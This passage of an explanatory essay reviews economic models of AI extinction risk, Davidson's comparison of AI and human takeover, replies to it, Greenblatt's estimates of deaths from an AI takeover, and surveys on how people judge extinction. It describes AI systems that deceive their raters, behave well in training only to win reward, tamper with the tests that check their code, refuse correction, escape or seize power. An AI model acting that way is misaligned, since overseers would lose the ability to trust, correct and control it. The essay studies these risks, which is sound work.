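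Lock-in is the most direct way to keep the risk low for so long. A permanent regime with complete control over dangerous technology could end the time of perils, even if it were the dictatorship in future 4. It would also determine the quality of nearly everything afterwards. Surviving and Flourishing are separate targets in the model, but a decision about who controls such a regime could settle both.

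## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a future's value depends partly on how well people would use billions of galaxies. Governments rarely value outcomes this way. When a transport department decides whether to build a crash barrier, it considers how much people would pay to be slightly safer. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US government estimates it at around $10 million.

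Some economists apply the same reasoning to AI. They ask how much risk of extinction a typical person should accept in return for faster growth or a longer life, and how much people should spend to lower that risk. They count the deaths of people now alive in full but give later generations little or no weight. On the total view, later generations make up nearly all of the loss.

Valuing each of the eight billion people now alive at $10 million gives a total of $80 quadrillion, about 145 times the $550 trillion assigned to extinction on the loss-of-control scale. That total overstates what the world could pay, since most people are much poorer than Americans.

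### Faster growth and a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from running the AI for a year is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so running it is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and people should switch the AI off at once.

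As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption, so at some point they should stop. They reach it when

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they consume 55 times as much and have taken a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they consume 57% more and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

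Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they switch the AI on. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if everyone survives)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when AI brings 10% growth or, in the extreme case, immediate infinite consumption.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
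|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, people today are at 6 and infinite consumption would take them only to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually get them much of the way there, so it isn't worth risking much to arrive sooner. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is hard to imagine many parents accepting a 99% chance that their family dies for a 1% chance of unlimited consumption.

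Longer lives make much more difference than wealth because extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and people face a 1% yearly chance of dying, so a constant stream of wellbeing is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of it today. If AI halves the death rate, that rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years, which alone would justify a 25% chance of extinction.

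These models use a "typical person", which obscures some disagreement between rich and poor. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for growth than rich people do. A farmer without clean water and a well-off retired lawyer could agree on every fact about AI and still want different policies.

### How much to spend on safety

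In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (draft, March 2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 6% of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% mortality risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, so a loss of about $3,400 each looks modest. But the restrictions didn't remove the whole risk, and he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison mainly shows that a country can give up this much when people are frightened.

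What people should actually spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's formula is

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income people spend on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. With the deliberately cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, s is 1.8%.

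For his full model, Jones assumes that:

- the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- no amount of money could remove more than half of it;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

His answer is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9% to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%, and the average answer was 8.1%. In 65% of the simulations people should spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% they should spend nothing because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

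These answers seem too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The draft appears to count only a tenth of the cost, because it values lives in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period. The 1.8% from the short formula would likewise be a share of one year's income, not of every year's.

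With the full cost included, the optimal amount to spend in the main example is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and the optimal amount rises to about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 16% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and expects the danger within a decade can therefore still defend very large budgets. The assumption about effectiveness is also a guess. If the first few billion dollars of safety research did far more good than later billions, some spending would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

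### Doom at once or later

Jones treats extinction as something that either happens when people switch AI on or never happens. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for later disasters too. They ask four questions:

1. Will anyone build transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁)?
2. If so, will it take over (p₂)?
3. If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃)?
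4. If they don't, will it refuse correction when they go wrong later (p₄)?

The chance of doom, by which Growiec and Prettner mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

It is the chance that AI takes over with bad goals, plus the chance that it takes over with good goals that later go bad and that nobody can correct. With made-up values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 25%, each route contributes 8%, for a total of 16%.

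Disasters could also happen later. An AI told to raise consumption might overlook something people need, such as breathable air. This might do no harm until the AI invents a way to make more goods without breathable air. Rapid growth might also slowly poison the environment, or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how high the risk could be before people would be better off without the technology, but they don't estimate the four probabilities. They assume the economy grows 1.75% a year if AI doesn't take over, because slow human decisions limit growth. In their main example, an AI takeover raises growth to 30% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year.

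With logarithmic utility, a planner should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction, or even certain extinction if it is at least 42 years away. Many of today's children would still be alive then, but at a 3% discount rate their wellbeing in 42 years counts for less than a third as much as wellbeing now. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 0.001%, and certain extinction must be at least about 379 years away.

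That 0.001% is thousands of times lower than the 4.9% or 7.1% Jones found at the same coefficient, mostly because the models value life today differently. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times what they need to survive. This puts them within a few thousandths of a percent of the maximum possible wellbeing, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion to someone who spends $40,000 a year. If we use Jones's figure of six years instead and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.001% to about 8%. The 8% seems more reasonable, because few people who buy cars or choose jobs act as if a year of life were worth $2 billion.

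Another of their results doesn't fit the model. They conclude that a planner could accept a 30% chance of immediate extinction and a further 30% chance of extinction later, if the later danger is at least 1,785 years away. But the immediate risk alone is far above their limit of 0.001%, so the planner should refuse however distant the later danger is.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates of the value of safety are more convincing. They estimate that even with logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with growth of 30% a year they would return to today's standard of living in about seven years. It is also the most they should give up for complete safety, which no research programme can guarantee.

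### When to launch superintelligence

Delaying superintelligence is another way to reduce the risk, since researchers can use the time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive today, unlike in his earlier argument about astronomical waste.

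Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately rather than never would therefore increase life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose it starts at 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to wait about seven years and launch when the risk is down to about 10%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and there is no point in waiting if it hardly falls.

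The best launch date varies with age. In the same example, someone with eight years left should prefer to launch after about a year and a half, at a 36% risk, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nine years, until the risk is about 7%. Bostrom also finds that discounting the future usually favours a longer wait by itself, while expecting much better lives after the launch favours a shorter one. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

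Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply defending it describes its focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible moral view.

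A deeper problem is that average life expectancy doesn't distinguish a risk everyone shares from the sacrifice of some people for others. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his "risk of extinction" could also mean the expected share of people who die. Imagine a launch that would certainly kill 96.5% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 49, but hardly anyone would compare this to an operation to save a patient. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people.

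### When future generations count

In Jones's model of growth and extinction, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. With a coefficient of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, and this limit approaches zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also doubles lifespans, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

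Jones explains this surprising result with a simpler example. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles. Someone who adds up all wellbeing should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for that doubling. The argument assumes there is room for the extra people. If the Earth could support only ten billion, longer lives would require fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. The gain would also be much smaller if ordinary medicine could double lifespans a century later without the risk.

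Counting future generations changes Bostrom's timing more predictably. On the total view, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that danger is 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence would end it. Starting from the same 50% risk from AI, people should wait about 21 years instead of seven, until that risk is below 0.5%. If other dangers are greater, the wait is shorter. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more.

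Jones adds to his spending model one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life. With the full cost of spending included, this raises optimal spending in his main example from zero to about 5% of GDP a year, even at a 1% risk.

### Futures the models leave out

All these models score extinction at zero whether or not AI successors survive, so they can't distinguish future 1 from future 2. They also can't represent s-risks, because they don't let anyone's wellbeing fall below zero. The scores below for the other four futures are inferred from each model's assumptions.

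| Reference future | Jones | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Human survival under AI control | No separate score | Best of all if the AI serves people well and accepts correction, otherwise doom | A success if people live long and well |
| 4. Permanent rule by a few | No separate score | Left out | A success if people live long and well |
| 5. Democracy that stays as it is | Depends only on wealth and lifespan | Slow growth without AI takeover | Depends only on lifespan and quality of life |
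| 6. Democracy that can change course | Same as future 5 if equally rich and long-lived | Same as future 5 | Same as future 5 if lives are equally long and good |

The results could change a great deal if people survived a loss of control. In Jones's example with 10% growth, a coefficient of 2 and no gain in lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If a failed launch left people alive under AI control but half as well off as they would have been without AI, the limit would be about 9%. If it left them just as well off, any risk would be acceptable, because the model gives self-government no value of its own. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, group permanent disempowerment with extinction. Their framework counts a comfortable population as doomed if it lives under an AI that nobody can correct, but as living in the best possible world if the AI is equally kind and can be corrected.

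The most serious omission from these models is dictatorship. Growiec and Prettner deliberately exclude the misuse of AI by people, and nobody owns or commands AI in Jones's models. Bostrom discusses the danger only when he considers pauses, which might move AI work into secret military projects or require enforcement that becomes totalitarian. In his simplest calculation, 1,400 years under a dictator would be better than 40 years of freedom unless each year under the dictator was less than one thirty-fifth as good as a free one. Someone who thinks no length of life could make up for permanent subjection would have to reject the calculation, even if its forecasts were accurate.

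## Expert judgement on takeover by AI and takeover by people

The economic models leave out dictatorship, so we can't use them to judge whether a takeover by AI would be worse than a takeover by people. We can't use history either, because neither has happened on a world scale. Anyone comparing them has to reason from what they know about dictators, how companies train AI systems, and who would want that much power.

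Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compared takeover by AI with takeover by people in a note that he posted in January 2025 and revised in May. An AI takeover could lead to future 2 (extinction with AI successors) or future 3 (human survival under AI control), and a human takeover leads to future 4 (permanent rule by a few) if it lasts. Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. Forethought labels the note as rough research and warns readers not to put too much confidence in its methods or conclusions.

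### Why an AI might rule better than a person

Davidson first compares ordinary people with current AI systems, leaving takeover aside. People fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas current models strike him as patient, honest, humble and kind. He thinks this difference comes from what each has learned. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from small betrayals, such as taking credit for a colleague's idea. AI developers mostly reward models for appearing helpful and kind. They can also watch a model's behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than a parent can watch a child.

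Davidson doubts that this will continue unchanged. A superhuman model might fool the people who rate its work, so developers would end up rewarding deception. Companies are also running short of internet text, so they may train future systems largely on automated tasks, in which a program checks whether software runs or who won a game. That kind of training encourages drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. A system with those drives might use most of the universe for something no human would value. Davidson still expects it to keep some kindness from its other training, and so to create a lot of value along with the waste.

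He expects the mixture to vary between jobs, with AI systems that work as carers, teachers or salespeople getting plenty of training in kindness, and systems for research, engineering or logistics getting little. This weakens his case, since a system that designs software and robots is better placed to seize power than one that teaches. As a remedy, he suggests training a programming system inside a simulated company, where people sometimes check how it treats its colleagues and customers.

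### Who would seize power

The average person would never try to take over the world, and perhaps the average AI wouldn't either. The useful comparison is between the people who would try and the AI systems that would try, both of which are probably worse than average.

An AI takeover would mean the developers had failed at something important. Davidson adds that we know roughly how much human values vary, since nearly everyone likes friendship, games and pleasure, but very little about how much AI values might vary. If AI values vary more, the worst AI systems could be far worse than the worst people, even if the average AI is nicer than the average person.

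Davidson then corrects this argument. Respect for the law, property and other people's freedom keeps most people from seizing power, but it has only a loose connection with what they would do if they ruled. A doctor who wants to cure every disease might do enormous good as ruler of the world, but she doesn't try to seize power. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. Davidson also doubts that an AI would care about anything truly alien, because he thinks AI systems and people naturally divide the world into the same broad concepts.

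Davidson expects people who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have some of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and psychopathy). Such a ruler might torture enemies out of sadism or revenge, which would be an s-risk on a large enough scale. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive. Davidson also thinks human rulers are more likely than AI to make a disastrous mistake, for instance in responding to threats, and he gives this a lot of weight. But it should count for much less if the ruler takes advice from AI, and he accepts that such advice could close the gap.

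Davidson revised the note slightly between January and May, but his conclusion stayed the same. In the January summary, he said that AI might have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile, and that this was less likely for a human. In May he replaced this with the suggestion that developers might partly succeed in giving an AI good values even if it seized power. He also softened his claim that human usurpers are likely to have dark triad traits, saying only that they are more likely than others to have them.

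### The selection effect in numbers

Whether selection makes AI look worse than people depends on what it selects for. In an example with invented figures, which don't come from Davidson, each person and AI system gets a score for how good their values are. People's scores average 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI systems average 1, so the typical system has better values than the typical person, but their spread is 2 because nobody is sure what they will value.

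Suppose that only those who score below −1 seize power, which is the worst 16% of each group. The people who seize power then score −1.53 on average and the AI systems −2.05, so the AI takeover is worse even though the average AI is nicer than the average person.

Now suppose that power goes to the 16% of each group with the least respect for rules, whatever their values. In people, respect for rules and good values go closely together, with a correlation of 0.8. In AI the correlation is only 0.3, because developers might succeed at teaching one and fail at teaching the other. The average score of those who seize power is

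group average − 1.525 × spread × correlation

where 1.525 is how many spreads below the average the lowest 16% of a bell curve lie, taken together. AI systems now come out at 1 − 1.525 × 2 × 0.3, or about 0.09, and people at −1.22.

| | Average before selection | Average if bad values lead to takeover | Average if disregard for rules leads to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | −2.05 | 0.09 |
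| People | 0 | −1.53 | −1.22 |

The order has reversed again, even though the values of AI systems and people in general haven't changed. If the correlation were the same in both groups, a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover only if that correlation were above about 0.66. The result also depends on the starting averages. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.8, a human takeover becomes better if the average AI scores below about −0.3, which is only slightly worse than the average person.

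A single score also doesn't distinguish a wasted future from a cruel one. An AI that covered the galaxies with pointless factories would leave a future worth about zero, but a vengeful dictator could leave one worth far less than zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a human takeover has a 95% chance of a future worth 40 and a 5% chance of one worth −1,000, while an AI takeover has a 20% chance of a future worth 40 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. The human takeover would usually turn out better, but its expected value is −12, compared with 8 for the AI takeover. If the chance of cruelty were 2% instead of 5%, the human takeover would have the higher expected value, about 19.

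### Replies from LessWrong readers

In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's January version, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he thought the argument was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. He would accept it if developers kept to training on human text with a small amount of human feedback. But he expected them to do much more training that rewards a system for its results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and he thought this would make good values much harder to instil. When Davidson asked whether that affected how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it was, Hubinger said it affected both. His view amounts to lowering the average AI's score in the numerical example, which can reverse the ranking by itself.

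Another critic objected that systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One program meant to recognise tumours learned instead to recognise the rulers that doctors place next to them in photographs. A superintelligence with a goal like that might have no use for people. The critic also pointed out that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas a great many possible AI goals would lead to extinction.

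A defender of Davidson's view replied that no human has ever had enough power to do without other people. Hitler needed soldiers, workers and an inner circle. A ruler who could replace all of them with AI systems might kill nearly everyone he disliked. The critic answered that once people are fed and safe, most of what they want involves others, whether they want love or submission. Even a selfish ruler would therefore probably keep some people around. This is a decent reason to think a dictator wouldn't cause extinction, but it gives little reason to think people would live well under him.

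One commenter had often heard people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies s-risks, discuss the question, and recalled that several had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. The commenter came away from Davidson's arguments with the same opinion, despite the note's title. Davidson and the commenter had both considered cruelty, alien goals and the selection effect, and differed mainly in how they weighed them.

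Another reader thought the averages were irrelevant to someone deciding whether to work on alignment, who should instead compare worlds where developers narrowly fail with worlds where they narrowly succeed. An AI from a narrow failure is more likely to have kept some human values, so this comparison should be more favourable to AI than one that also includes complete failures.

### How current models behave

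The argument starts from the claim that current models are nicer than people, and some evidence supports it. A reader of Davidson's January version collected experiments in which language models played games about sharing and trust. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But models differed a lot. When successive generations of AI agents could donate to one another, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed cooperative, while those running on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help. The reader added that generosity was easy for the models because they had nothing to lose.

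However, AI agents given programming tasks sometimes tamper with the tests that check their work instead of solving the problem. A student who rewrote an exam to fit her answers would be cheating, so it is hard to describe these systems as simply nicer than people.

But this kind of cheating is much closer to the single-minded drives that Davidson worried about than to cruelty. It is mainly evidence of low respect for rules, so it makes an AI takeover look more likely but gives much less information about what the AI would do with the world afterwards.

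Good behaviour during training is also weak evidence that an AI system has good goals. A system clever enough to take over would be clever enough to behave well in training whatever its goals, because that would get it the highest reward.

### Whether a dictator's future could turn out well

Even a selfish ruler might produce a good future. Davidson points out that many ruthless people are ruthless because it gets them something. Someone who already ran the world, with advanced technology and more wealth than they could use, would have less to gain by mistreating anybody. Helping people would also require almost no sacrifice. A president today has to raise taxes or cut another programme to build hospitals, but a ruler with a loyal superintelligence could tell it to make everyone healthy and rich. On this view, the ruler would need only slightly more goodwill than malice to produce a good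 future.

This argument is more plausible than it first sounds, but it has some gaps. A ruler might be generous to most people and merciless to a minority, as many have been. Strong political or religious convictions could make things worse than greed, because a believer might want to control how everyone lives, and extra wealth doesn't weaken that wish. Security doesn't always make rulers gentler. Stalin began the Great Terror years after he had defeated his main rivals.

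Distance could limit the damage a dictator does. Power-hungry people usually care about those around them and seldom about life in other galaxies, so a dictator might make the Earth miserable but let distant settlements flourish. On the total view, that would be a good outcome if nearly everyone lived far away. But a ruler who feared rebellion, or wanted to live as long as physically possible, would have a reason to send machines to control the distant settlements too.

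Time might also help, since people tend to become more agreeable as they age, and a ruler who lived for ten thousand years could mellow or grow bored with domination. But nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane for that long, let alone become wiser. A ruler who had used AI to fix the regime's goals in advance might also no longer be free to change course.

### When one takeover prevents another

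The ranking can have unpleasant implications for policy. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, the future is worth 80 out of 100 on average. A human takeover that ended the race to build AI, and with it the risk of an AI takeover, would leave a future worth 90, so someone who accepted these figures would seem to have a reason to welcome a human takeover.

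The calculation assumes that a coup makes an AI takeover impossible, but attempting a coup could easily make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to train AI systems to hide their loyalties from auditors and give them military power before anyone had checked them properly. They couldn't rely on human staff to supervise the machines, because most people would oppose the plot. If there were more than about an 11% chance that the AI would keep the power for itself, the coup would lower the expected value of the future. Even below that level, the coup would deprive eight billion people of any say in how they are governed.

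People can often reduce both dangers without having to choose between them. Auditing AI systems for hidden goals helps catch both an AI with plans of its own and one that secretly serves its company's chief executive. Strong security makes it harder for a model to escape and for thieves to steal it. The choice is harder to avoid when a single government could hold all the most advanced AI.

### Judging without cases

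Nobody can check judgements about world takeovers against outcomes, as we can with weather forecasts. Dictatorships are the closest historical cases, but they are misleading because every dictator so far has needed soldiers and officials and could have lost power. A perfectly secure ruler would be kinder than these dictators if their cruelty came from fear, but worse if their dependence on other people held them back.

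For this reason, Davidson's leaning is weak evidence that an AI takeover would be less bad. His reasoning is more useful, since it identifies what the answer depends on, including how closely respect for rules correlates with good values. Researchers can study that correlation in current models, though the results may not hold for a superintelligence. Reasoning can also rule out some bad arguments, such as that a human takeover would be better just because people are human, or that an AI takeover would be better just because chatbots are polite.

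### Whether people would survive an AI takeover

Whether an AI takeover led to extinction or to survival under AI control would matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone. It could use all living things as fuel, or collect so much of the Sun's light that the Earth froze. It would also have a reason to get rid of us, because we might build another superintelligence to compete with it. Many horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like horses, but Soares thinks that getting an AI to like us even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

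In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster also predicts that, by default, AI will take over and humans will go extinct, because superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without us, not because it would hate us.

Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only between a billionth and a trillionth. He argued that an AI could easily care about people enough to give that up, since human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year, on all sorts of things, including helping aliens and respecting gods they doubt exist.

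He considered other causes of death more likely than complete indifference. AI systems at war with each other might need every advantage and so take resources people depend on. A fairly weak AI might have to threaten or kill people to win. Another might have a goal that left no room for us, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Soares replied that he didn't expect long wars between AI systems. He accepted that an AI might care a little about something resembling humans, but thought it would probably build an altered imitation of us instead of keeping the originals.

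Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about 50% of the people then alive to die on average. He defines death broadly, so it includes cases such as an AI rewiring people's brains without consent until they are effectively different people. He puts the chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover kills every human within 300 years, at about 25%.

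| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth destroys the human habitat | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth hasn't killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AI systems actively want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which raises the average death toll by about another quarter of the population.

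Most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from the first row. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and even protecting the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of their eventual resources. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared about us or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI systems might be impatient, compete too fiercely for any of them to slow down, or never get round to it, as people rarely get round to their least important plans. This leaves about a 70% chance that small motives save most people from industrial growth. He raises that to about 75% after allowing for AI systems with stronger motives or no wish to expand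 quickly.

The 85% chance of even slight concern is a guess, and the other estimates depend on it. A reader who liked the reasoning couldn't put it above 10–15%. At 12.5%, the chance that small motives save most people falls from about 70% to 10%.

Critics also question whether slight concern would lead to any action, because even a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. Someone who slightly likes an old chair may keep it if they lose nothing by doing so, but won't turn down a mansion for it. Greenblatt answers that he means the kind of concern that would lead an AI to give up a small share of its resources, however much it had. He points out that even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. Most people wouldn't, but the critics doubt that AI systems will share this attitude. *Permanent Disempowerment is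 the Baseline* likewise holds that AI systems firmly in control would need few resources to keep humans alive, but that they would do so only if they were sufficiently aligned with human interests.

Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point: a superintelligence that escaped human control would permanently ruin the future, and at best people would end up something like zoo animals. He expected any weak preference the AI had about humans to become distorted, so that it wouldn't choose to keep people as they are now. He also thought that being copied and sold to aliens, one way people might survive, was close enough to death that a warning needn't mention it.

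On the total view, the dispute over deaths matters little, because a few billion people in a zoo would be a tiny part of what the universe could have contained. Greenblatt himself thinks that learning whether 25% or 90% of people would die shouldn't usually change what anyone does. But as someone objected in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

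Those people may also disagree with Davidson's ranking. If an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average, about four billion people would die. The Khmer Rouge, one of the deadliest regimes in history for its size, killed between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodia's population, and a world government that killed the same share would kill up to two billion. A dictator with no need for workers or soldiers could be worse than any so far. Still, a parent who accepted Greenblatt's estimate could agree with Davidson that AI might make better use of the distant future but prefer a human takeover because it would give her children a better chance of growing up.

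## Experiments and surveys on what people prefer

Unlike most people, Davidson, Greenblatt and their critics think about AI takeover professionally or as a serious hobby. Psychologists and pollsters have asked much larger groups related questions, such as how bad human extinction would be and how likely AI is to cause it. Most of the polls measure what people expect rather than which future they would choose.

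### How the public judges extinction

Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war with some survivors than between that war and extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his guess on about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and from students at the University of Oxford.

In an initial survey of 183 Americans about extinction in general, 78% said it would be bad. On average, they thought reducing the risk deserved funding more than education, health care and other areas of government did. They were less sure whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they leaned only slightly towards the total view.

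People who thought happy new people improve the world were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.51, for people who expected a better future, and it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how bad people thought extinction would be. On average, people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

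The main experiment involved 1,251 British adults. In the basic version, they ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Anyone who chose the latter counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

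Other participants saw one of four altered versions:

- The catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- The catastrophes left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but killed nobody.
- The catastrophes killed people as before, but a note asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.
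- Humanity would certainly recover from the smaller catastrophe and then live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or sadness.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

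| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. But a few sentences about the future changed many answers, and most people agreed with him when told the future would be a utopia. The infertility result is the least certain, because the difference from the basic version was clear in Britain but could have been due to chance in the United States.

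### Why the answers changed

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. Judged by those deaths alone, killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone. People also tend to overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. How much they think extinction would destroy depends partly on how good they expect the future to be.

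A little algebra makes this explanation clearer. Let H be the harm of killing everyone now alive and F the loss of humanity's future. If harm is proportional to deaths and the survivors recover, the first difference is 0.8H and the second is 0.2H + F. The second is greater only if

F > 0.6H

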